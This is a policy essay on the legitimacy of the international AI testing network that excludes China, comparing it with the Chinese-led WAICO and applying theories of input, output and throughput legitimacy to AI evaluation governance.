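# The legitimacy of AI testing regimes that exclude China, and the Chinese-led alternatives

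## What is the international AI testing network, and how did China come to be outside it?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") is a group of governments that work together on methods for testing advanced AI models. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China, the largest AI power outside the group, has never been a member.

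Critics say that leaving China out makes the network look like a Western bloc, especially to developing countries, and will split testing standards or strengthen a rival regime. Supporters answer that a small group whose members trust one another gets more technical work done. The argument became more pressing in July 2026, when 29 states signed the treaty for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed.

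### What governments test, and why they compare methods

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists cyber, chemical and biological misuse as typical subjects. In 2023, for example, the British government planned to study whether a language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. To test this, testers have to decide what would count as help, choose tasks, set the tools and computing time the model gets, run the tasks and score the output. Any of these choices can change the result. A model that fails when simply asked a question may succeed once the testers improve the prompt or let it run software. Specialists call this work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation".

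How hard testers should push a model to perform well depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to know the worst a criminal could do with a model need to see its best performance. For a customer-service system, it makes more sense to test the model as customers use it. The Network's members agreed on roughly this principle after a meeting in late 2025, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

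AI safety institutes, such as Britain's UK AISI, are state-backed technical bodies that study and test advanced models. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), describes their three jobs as research, testing, and guidance for industry. They can test a model before release only if the company gives them access. In 2024, OpenAI gave the American and British institutes early access to its o1 model, as ABC News reported in *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The institutes differ in what they do; the EU's AI Office, for instance, is a regulator that does almost no research. Several have changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST.

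Institutes that test the same model can get different results because of small differences in method. American, British and Singaporean testers encountered this problem in the Network's first joint exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, according to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024). CSIS argues that if ten jurisdictions each demand proof of safety by a different metric, the cost to companies is often prohibitive. Sharing results also saves institutes from repeating one another's work and lets an institute with no access to a model learn from one that has it.

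There are limits to what institutes will share, though, and these are directly relevant to China. Adan and colleagues point out that institutes may want to withhold elicitation techniques, or details of a model's architecture, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems. Results on a model's skill at cyberattacks touch on national security. Even friendly governments will withhold some of this from each other, and Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share the most sensitive methods only with those whose countries already share intelligence.

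### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the British government thought it critical to invite China, and that the invitation caused significant controversy. Some American officials reportedly opposed it. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, and China was among the 28 countries that, with the EU, agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of the most advanced AI. At the same summit, the UK and the US announced the first two AI safety institutes.

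The organisers of the Bletchley summit invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session, and the hosts of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, did the same, as CSIS explains in *The AI Seoul Summit*. This exclusion mattered because the leaders founded the Network.

On 21 May 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US signed the network's founding document, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and referred to a statement on safety testing from the leaders' session at Bletchley, which was also closed to China. Ministers met the next day and agreed a separate text, as Australia's Department of Industry records in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the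 AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists China among the governments at that second meeting.

The invitation list indicates that China was not in the session of the Seoul summit where the statement was signed. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* correctly says that Chinese representatives attended the summit but did not sign the statement, though this wording can easily suggest that China turned the Network down.

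In September 2024, the US government announced the Network's first meeting and named the participants. Kenya was included although it had not signed the Seoul Statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed, would take part only through the EU. In the announcement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024), Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". That phrase fits the list, but she was describing the administration's AI policy in general, so it is only weak evidence that countries had to meet that description to join the Network.

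The Network's members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US as chair. They adopted a mission statement with four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images used for fraud. Scientists from governments outside the Network also attended. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), but China was not a formal member.

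### A new name and new American aims

Two months later a new US administration took office. It put AI opportunity ahead of safety, renamed the American institute in June 2025 and largely dismantled USAID, the aid agency that was supposed to provide $3.8 million of the research money. The Network's members continued to meet, first in Vancouver under the old name and then in San Diego in early December 2025, where they confirmed the new one and the UK became Network Coordinator. The official explanation for the new name, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), was that the work had to keep pace with the technology.

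American officials have been more open about what they want from the Network. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* described CAISI's participation as a way to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is one member's account of its own motives, and the British announcements about the Network contain nothing like it, but it makes the Network harder to present as purely scientific.

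The Network's most recent large meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. Its first best-practice guidance, for outside organisations that test AI models, came out at the same time. The members said they would work next on further guidance, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

### What the Network does and does not do

The Network's members compare and agree on methods, run joint testing exercises, and publish guidance. All of this is voluntary. The Seoul Statement is a declaration of intent, under which joint steps "may include" exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models, and monitoring incidents.

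The Network does not license models, decide which ones may go on sale, or rule on whether a given model is safe. It cannot bind its members or companies. CSIS hoped in 2024 that AI safety institutes might one day do for AI what the US road-safety agency does for cars, which it crash-tests and rates out of five stars, but the Network has produced no such rating. Companies that let governments test unreleased models do so through arrangements with individual institutes. Adan and colleagues advised against moving those arrangements to the Network. They thought the information was too sensitive to share among ten members, and they noted that the Network cannot make a company comply.

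The Network lacks powers of its own, but it could still influence regulation, because some of its members have legal authority at home and can borrow from what the group agrees. The clearest case is the EU, whose AI Office had to draw up codes of practice for developers of the largest models under the EU's AI Act. The Office might draw on the Network's work, CSIS expected, if that work was mature enough. CSIS argued that the US should take part for this reason, since it could then influence rules that would fall mostly on American companies. By the same reasoning, China has a practical interest in joining, at least for those of its companies that want to sell in Europe.

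### Who can join

The Network has no published entry criteria. None appear in the Seoul Statement, the American fact sheet for the launch, or the British announcements of December 2025 and July 2026. When Adan and colleagues examined the Network just before the San Francisco meeting, they found no secretariat and no formal procedure for deciding eligibility or anything else. They thought it was better regarded as a gathering of organisations than as an organisation. According to the launch fact sheet, members would discuss governance and structure in San Francisco, but they have published no membership rules since.

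The network's closest thing to a membership criterion is a description of its participants. The U.S. Department of Commerce invited experts from each member's AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The members' mission statement, which Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), similarly describes them as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. This is a loose standard, and the founders did not apply it strictly. Elmgren and Guest point out that neither Kenya nor Australia had set up an institute when the invitations went out. Kenya had not signed the Seoul Statement either, so a government could evidently become a founding member without having an institute or signing the statement.

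Membership has not changed since. The launch documents refer to ten "initial" members, which suggests that the founders expected more, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) lists the same ten. No announcement of a government joining or leaving surfaced between then and early December 2026.

### Was China refused, not invited, or not interested?

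The public evidence best supports the view that China was not invited, at least for the founding. It had no invitation to the leaders' session in Seoul, and Elmgren and Guest, writing in the week of the San Francisco meeting, state that it was not invited to that either. They are credible but unofficial sources, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have given a public account of the decision. The closest thing to an official account is an interview with Raimondo two months before the San Francisco meeting. ABC News noted that China was not part of the Network and quoted Raimondo as saying that officials were still working out who else might come "in terms of scientists". The US government seems to have already decided which states to invite, while still considering individuals.

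A refusal is a different matter, since it requires a request. No public document records a Chinese application to join, or a rejection.

It is harder to say whether China wanted to join in 2024. Elmgren and Guest offer several informed guesses about why it might have held back. Institutions in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national institute. Copying a British and American invention would have conflicted with China's ambitions to lead on AI governance. Building an institute to join a Western-led club and then being turned away would have been embarrassing. There is also evidence that China was interested. It had attended both summits, and in July 2024 two of its most prominent computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part in the network then forming. DigiChina considered much the same possibilities a few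 months later and concluded that the "back story remains unclear".

China's lack of an AI safety institute, a popular explanation for its absence from the network, can't be the only reason, because Kenya and Australia joined without one. China also had several state-linked bodies that already tested models, and the British institute had met one of them in Beijing the month before the San Francisco meeting. Still, DigiChina thought the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason, and having no obvious counterpart must have made an invitation more complicated.

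That explanation stopped applying in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, its main function is to represent China in international discussions, including those with other institutes. Almost two years later, China is still outside the Network, and there is no public sign that the association has applied or that any member has proposed it. The American institute now describes its own participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence, so Washington would be very unlikely to agree to an invitation. It is unknown whether an invitation would need Washington's agreement, because the members have never published admission rules.

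## What would make an AI testing regime legitimate?

A critic who calls the Network illegitimate could mean that it has no justified claim to be heeded, or that governments and publics outside it do not believe it has one. The first is a charge about normative legitimacy, the second about perceived legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, illustrate the difference with the World Trade Organization. People who argue over whether the WTO is legitimate usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people think it does.

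The charge that the Network lacks support in Africa or Asia needs different evidence from the charge that it doesn't deserve support. Government statements and surveys can establish only the first. A government may distrust a careful and honest testing body because it wasn't involved, or welcome a sloppy one that makes its own companies look good. Perception still matters in practice, because a body that exists to coordinate others can only do so if they think it is worth supporting.

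A ministry may use the Network's methods simply because they are free, without regarding the Network as legitimate. The philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane use the word "legitimacy" only where people have a reason to follow an institution's rule that doesn't depend on having examined and approved of it. The closest equivalent in AI testing is mutual recognition, where a regulator accepts a foreign result without repeating the test.

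### Participation, results and process

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of democratic legitimacy, using Abraham Lincoln's phrases. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", comes from decisions that express the preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", comes from decisions that serve those people's common interest by dealing with problems people cannot solve on their own.

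For a test of whether a model helps a novice make a chemical weapon, input legitimacy depends on whether the people the test affects, such as developers, buyers and the public, had some say in it, usually through their governments. Output legitimacy depends on whether the test identifies dangerous models. A test can have one without the other, since 150 states could agree on a test that identifies no dangerous models, and four good chemists could write an excellent one without consulting anyone.

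Most complaints about China's absence concern input legitimacy, while most defences of the Network concern output legitimacy. Scharpf's work gives some support to both sides. Consensus provides strong input legitimacy, since a party that agreed to a decision can hardly complain about it, but where interests conflict, the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution. That is close to the argument for a small group of governments that trust one another. But Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that strength on one side cannot fully make up for weakness on the other, at least within a democratic state. A government that was not consulted about a chemical weapons test could still object to being left out, even if the test were accurate.

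Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output: how well it works, how transparent it is, how open it is to outside groups, and whether the people running it are accountable. Suppose two institutes run the same test on the same model and publish the same score. If only one also publishes its prompts, the number of attempts and the terms on which the company gave access, and replies to its critics, that institute has much more throughput legitimacy.

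Professional AI evaluators already ask for something similar. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that outside evaluators working inside AI companies keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the nature of their access. It also asks companies to bring in several evaluators with differing viewpoints. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series of posts by Network members, similarly treats good reporting as a precondition for meaningful oversight.

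Throughput differs from the other two in that Schmidt thinks a good process will rarely persuade the public to overlook bad results or minimal participation, but a corrupt, incompetent or biased one damages trust however good the results are. If that holds for AI testing, publishing every prompt the Network uses might not satisfy governments that had no say, while one rigged test could discredit the rest of its work.

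Scharpf and Schmidt developed these ideas largely for the European Union, which has an elected parliament and the power to make binding law. The Network has neither, so any input legitimacy it has must come through its member governments.

### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits the Network better, because they wrote it for international bodies, including networks of regulators. They presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They reject the view that state consent is necessary and sufficient for legitimacy, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and because requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto.

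By this standard, which gives special weight to the consent of democracies, China's absence matters less than many critics suppose. The absence of India and Brazil, both large democracies, is a more serious problem, at least if the Network's methods come to affect them. But Chinese officials are unlikely to accept such a standard, so the Network could meet it in full without seeming any more legitimate to them.

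Buchanan and Keohane don't consider democratic consent enough either. A weak state may join a body because it has no practical alternative, and rich democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. They therefore add three substantive tests.

To be legitimate, an institution must be minimally morally acceptable, meaning it must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A testing body that certified surveillance software for rounding up an ethnic minority would fail this requirement even if its measurements were accurate, but ordinary work on test methods easily meets it.

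The institution must also provide a comparative benefit, meaning something that people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and would not be too difficult or expensive to switch to. The Network's claim would weaken, for example, if a UN body could produce equally good tests faster, or better ones at the same speed.

The third test is institutional integrity, which means that the institution's conduct must roughly match its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The equivalent in AI testing would be a body that promised every developer the same test but quietly went easier on companies from member countries.

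They do not require an institution to pass every test. The more tests it meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that does badly on one test might still deserve support if the alternatives were bad enough.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the tests, because insiders control the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who should assume the car is defective if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. They want institutions to justify their more controversial policies in public and give critics a timely chance to respond. Critics should also be able to challenge whom the institution answers to. The World Bank, they observe, was highly accountable for years, but to its biggest donors. The Network could satisfy all ten of its governments and still ignore a developer in Lagos or Chengdu.

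Full transparency is difficult in AI testing because some methods are dangerous to publish. Buchanan and Keohane allow for exceptions, since their presumption in favour of transparency is "very strong but rebuttable". An institute could reasonably withhold a prompt that gets a model to write working malware, but it should tell outsiders what kind of thing it had withheld and why.

Outside critics also need some independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations have overlapping personnel and close ties to industry. Many also belong to an ecosystem that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. This is one critic's reading, and shared funding does not show that any test result is wrong. But if the groups that check testing bodies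 all depend on the same few donors, they are a weaker check than their number suggests.

### Does a body that only measures need anyone's consent?

Buchanan and Keohane define ruling as issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. The Network does not do this, so on a strict reading it does not need a right to rule.

In Scharpf's approach, the stronger the interests that a decision may override, the stronger the justification it needs. A threshold above which a model is too dangerous to sell could cost a company billions, so it needs a stronger justification than a convention for labelling test logs, which hurts nobody.

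Much of AI testing involves both agreeing on a common standard and choosing one that favours some parties over others. Buchanan and Keohane contrast global institutions with the rule of the road, where it hardly matters which side people drive on as long as they all choose the same one. File formats are similar, but it does matter which languages a safety test uses and how much computing time a competent tester must be able to afford. Scharpf argues that any regulation of competitive practices creates winners and losers among the competitors. He was replying to defenders of the EU who held that regulation for efficiency leaves everyone better off and so needs no democratic input. "Neutral" measurement also creates winners and losers once a score affects sales.

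Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that a voluntary method can become compulsory without any action by its developers if policymakers refer to it in regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be reproducible and demonstrably valid, as the Network's *Best Practice* (2026) mentions in a footnote. Companies that have to show this will look for official guidance, and a guide from ten governments is an obvious candidate.

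Buyers can also make a testing method compulsory. In its request for comments on a draft testing guide, NIST lists better-informed procurement decisions among the benefits of good evaluation practice. If a health ministry then writes the guide's method into a tender, every bidder has to follow it.

Demand for such requirements is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers American state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

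The Network's defenders can fairly reply that the regulator makes the rule and answers to its own voters. Scharpf traces the legitimacy of the EU's central institutions back to national governments and parliaments in much the same way, and recommends that groups of willing states adopt common solutions that apply only to themselves. But such rules can also affect people outside those states. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could be legitimate in Germany and still put people out of work in France, where voters had no say in them. A Chinese developer that wants to sell in Europe is similarly affected by rules from a regulator that doesn't answer to it.

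Honest work and open publication are probably enough to make a testing method legitimate until people are disadvantaged by not using it and have no practical alternative. After that, those people have a good claim to be heard, though this need not mean a seat or a veto.

### Three possible memberships compared

Fort's September 2024 paper compares three groups that might set safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It rates each on legitimacy, technical expertise and responsiveness, which is how fast the group can make and revise standards.

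| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US, possibly with the other signatories, and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive body | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work internally |

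These ratings are Fort's judgements, and the table is harsher than the text. The table lists the first group's legitimacy as "Low". In the text, Fort writes that exclusivity "might slightly decrease" it, because the group would consist mainly of rich countries, but that the safety institutes' standing might increase it, at least in allied countries. Quoting the table alone therefore makes the case against a like-minded group look stronger than Fort's argument does.

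The conclusion also depends heavily on how legitimacy is defined. Fort defines a legitimate standard as one that people trust, that a broad range of stakeholders helped to make, and that all the relevant countries endorse. This mixes normative with perceived legitimacy. It also means that a global body will almost always do well and a small one badly, however fair the small body's procedures are.

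The middle row is the most relevant to the argument about China. Fort expects the US and China to negotiate behind closed doors and mostly leave out industry, civil society and developing countries (the "Global Majority"). Giving China a seat would therefore do little to give developing countries a say. The arrangement's advantage is that standards backed by the two largest AI powers would probably spread.

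Fort models the inclusive body on the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers. National delegations have equal votes, but the process is slow, with standards typically revised every five years, and most members are general standards bodies without deep AI expertise. ISO and IEC raise money by selling their standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall. So an inclusive body can do badly on the kind of openness that Buchanan and Keohane care about.

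Fort doesn't recommend choosing one of the three. A like-minded group could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC for wider adoption, avoiding some of the trade-off. Fort wrote before the Network's first meeting and imagined the institutes as standard-setters, a role for which most would have needed a larger mandate. The low rating therefore applies to a job the Network has not formally taken on.

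### A worked case: the Network's guidance of July 2026

The Network's *Best Practice* is a guide to automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers. It names no individual authors and describes itself as "developed from the work of Network members". Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

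The guide's references give a better idea of whose work shaped it. It draws most heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it throughout. All the official documents among the 27 entries in its bibliography come from the US, the UK, Singapore or the EU. None comes from Kenya, the only African member, or from the other five members. Staff from those six members may well have influenced the drafting, but outsiders cannot check this.

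The guide contains no record of consultation. NIST reports that industry and technical organisations joined the Network's San Diego talks in December 2025, and UK AISI mentions industry leaders and civil society organisations in connection with the Seoul meeting. In these accounts, neither body says whether any of these outsiders saw a draft.

NIST did open its document to public comment until 31 March 2026, which gave outsiders an indirect route into the Network's guide. This may not have helped them much, because the guide came out almost four months later and still cites the initial draft, from before the comments. The Network could have consulted more widely. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the Evals-consensus project, which seeks agreement on testing practice through the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise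 their views after seeing the others' answers. It draws on people from policy, academia and industry, and anyone can volunteer.

Anyone can criticise the Network's guide, and this is fairly easy to do because the guide cites its sources and lists open questions, such as which steps a tester short of money should put first. But it gives no address for comments, no date for revision and no procedure for answering objections. Member governments can raise a complaint at the next meeting, while a Chinese laboratory or an Indian ministry can only publish one, with no assurance that anyone will read it.

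The guide is intended for a much larger group than the one that wrote it. According to its introduction, businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it" will need the services of the testers who use it. So some of the people who rely on it will live in countries that had no part in writing it.

The guide does reasonably well on Buchanan and Keohane's tests. It raises no human rights problem. Its comparative benefit is modest, since it mostly adapts existing advice for a particular audience. On integrity, NIST has said that the American institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and that the consensus reached in San Diego reflects many of the institute's efforts. That is ordinary behaviour for a government agency. It would become an integrity problem if the guide favoured American companies while claiming to be neutral, but nothing in the text does so.

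The guide also sets no pass marks and does not cover how to interpret results, so as advice it needs very little consent. Its weakness is throughput legitimacy, meaning the openness of the process that produced it, and that would become serious if a regulator or a large buyer made the guide compulsory. A comment period like NIST's, open to non-members and with published replies, would remove much of the problem. The Network could introduce one without deciding whether China should have a seat.

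## Does a network without China amount to bloc politics?

The accusation that the Network is a political bloc depends on five claims, and few critics make all of them:

1. People all over the world use the same AI models, so the way a few governments test them affects everyone.
2. Governments outside the Network have no say in its methods.
3. The members are countries on good terms with Washington.
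4. Outsiders conclude from this that the Network exists to serve American or Western interests.
5. They therefore give its findings less weight.

The accusation has practical consequences mainly if the fifth claim is true, and that is the one with the least evidence behind it.

### Who the tests affect, and who has a say

The Network's officials accept the first claim. When the UK became coordinator in December 2025, Adam Beaumont, then interim director of its AI Security Institute, said that developers build and deploy advanced AI systems globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too", according to the UK government. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that models such as GPT-4 and Claude become de facto standards that other countries have to use, whatever their local needs.

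Narrow tests can harm outsiders, for example by covering too few languages. A tester who finds that a model refuses to help with a scam in English has learned little about what it will do in Hausa. UK AISI reports that the Network's members agreed after their San Diego meeting that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, and that evaluations should take this into account.

Non-members also have no formal say in the Network. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, the day after the WAICO treaty was signed. AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", he said, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. He was talking about AI in general, though, and the Network doesn't govern anything.

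The Network's defenders can add that its guidance is public and voluntary. A ministry in Brazil can use half of the guide and ignore the rest. That is a good answer to the complaint that the Network imposes its methods on others, at least until a regulator or a large buyer makes them compulsory. But it does little to address the concern of Okolo and Raji, who want developing countries to play a significant role in starting such efforts, not just sign documents that others have drafted.

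### The UN's count: seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts, in 2023. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) counted how many of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN each UN member state had joined. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US had joined all seven, while 118 states had joined none.

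The 118 states included 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They included only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group that combines Western Europe with countries such as Canada and Australia.

The figure of seven means less than it seems to, because only G7 countries could have scored seven out of seven. One of the seven items in the sample was a statement by G7 ministers, to which no other country could be party. The other six were the OECD principles on AI, the G20 principles on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley Declaration, and the ministers' declaration from Seoul.

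The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the advisory body left out. The body excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, the instruments with the widest support. It also excluded regional efforts, so it counted countries that had worked only through the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as not participating.

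The sample also leaves out the Network, because the Seoul text that the advisory body counted is the ministers' statement, not the leaders' statement that founded the Network. China is not one of the 118 countries, since it belongs to the G20 and signed the Bletchley Declaration. The count is therefore decent evidence that developing countries were absent from AI diplomacy, but it is not evidence about the exclusion of China.

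The advisory body correctly predicted that its analysis would be out of date within months. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and 29 states have signed the WAICO treaty. Okolo and Raji record that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI in April 2025, though the analysis wouldn't have counted it because it is a regional text.

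Chesterman (2026) still uses the old figures in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, rounding 118 down to a hundred and calling the seven initiatives the "most important" ones. Chesterman was the advisory body's principal researcher, but this description goes further than the original report, which calls the seven only a sample of prominent initiatives.

### Does membership follow institutes or alliances?

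In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) coded fifteen AI governance bodies and texts to measure how open they are. They classed the Network as "values-gated", with the narrowest membership. They classed WAICO, which they coded from China's proposal, as open to any state.

The classification is the paper's own, since the Network has never published a values test or any other entry rule. Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which, according to DigiChina, is the main contact point for China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The paper's scores are all published, so readers can check them.

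Their measure of what each body stands for has a more serious problem. They score how much each text emphasises certain principles, and then calculate:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score puts a body on the Western side of the map. But the formula subtracts safety, so a group that only tests models for safety will get a negative score whatever its politics. The Network's score of −1 partly reflects its role as a testing network.

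The network's membership is easier to explain as a choice of political friends than as a choice of countries with AI safety institutes, since Kenya and Australia had no such institutes at the time. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the UK are all treaty allies of the US, most EU countries belong to NATO, and Singapore is a close defence partner. The US named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024, three months before it announced the invitations.

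Being an American partner wasn't enough to become a member, however. Israel, New Zealand and the Philippines are not members. Adan and colleagues point out that the United Arab Emirates, another American partner, was also outside the Network despite developing AI close to the frontier.

India was not a founding member of the network, although it attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It also signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, according to a second Carnegie Endowment article (2024). That article was still arguing for an Indian safety institute, so the lack of one might explain India's absence.

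That explanation no longer works well, because the Indian government has since announced an institute. Its Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser describes the institute as a hub linked to universities and private partners, working with Indian data and languages. India also hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, where the Network planned to meet. But UK AISI's list of members that July did not include India.

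Nobody has publicly explained why India isn't a member. It may not have asked to join, perhaps because it prefers to keep its distance from American-led groups, or the members may not have wanted to expand. Having an institute doesn't automatically bring membership, but politics may not be the reason India is outside the network. No country has joined since the launch, so there is no record of how the members treat applicants.

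The two explanations are hard to separate because most of the countries with institutes in 2024 were rich American allies. My tentative reading of the list is that good relations with Washington were close to a requirement for the founding members, and that having an institute helped.

### What outsiders conclude from the list

Some Western officials have described the Network's purpose in political terms. American officials have spoken of like-minded partners and of countering authoritarian influence. Before the Bletchley summit, the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, was quoted by the opinion site MR Online as saying that China might not be welcome at sessions "where we have like-minded countries working together". The same article quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, arguing that any serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

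The Network's joint documents are much milder than its members' speeches, and so far they give outsiders less reason for suspicion. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* refers to sharing the benefits of AI "amongst countries at all stages of development", and the 2026 guide contains nothing that favours American companies.

Chinese views of the Network also vary. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article by two Chinese scholars in the state-run China Daily, describes China's absence as a deliberate decision to avoid "West-centric" efforts to set global norms, but then insists that China must not be excluded. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a country that stays away by choice has not been shut out. Chinese officials may well disagree among themselves about which is true.

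The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) takes a different tone. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and many of the contributors came from Chinese companies and state bodies. The paper lists the Network, without criticism, among American contributions to AI governance. It criticises export controls and technological blockades, and calls for a system centred on the UN.

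The evidence on whether governments discount the Network's findings consists mostly of predictions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that if the AI summits relied heavily on the Network, countries such as China "might feel excluded", which could undermine the summits' legitimacy. This is plausible, but it concerns the summits rather than the Network's test results. Fort's low legitimacy rating for a like-minded group was also a prediction.

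No government appears to have publicly rejected a Network method because China had no part in it. Governments have had little to reject, because the Network doesn't rule on whether models are safe. Joining WAICO isn't a rejection, since a country can sign that treaty and still use the Network's guide. Better evidence would be a government body, such as Indonesia's health ministry, choosing between the Network's methods and a rival set and giving its reasons.

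### The case for a small group

Defenders of the Network could concede that it is a group of friends and argue that it works for that reason. Few people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and the models change every few months. Adan and colleagues warn that cooperation gets harder as membership grows, and that a large group may settle for the lowest common denominator. New members might also have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity.

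Even the UN advisory body calls selectivity "understandable at an early stage", while arguing that wider representation becomes more important later. In Chesterman's summary, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds that small, informal groups of like-minded people have helped settle norms for new military technologies, which later became the basis for wider cooperation. Relying on such groups can also make the system more fragmented.

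Trust matters most where the information is sensitive. Companies give institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues think they may be less willing to do so if the results will be shared more widely. An American company would have good reason to worry about a list of its model's weaknesses reaching a government that backs its competitors. Institutes can also cooperate more closely if their governments agree on how much risk is acceptable, because they will then interpret each other's warnings the same way.

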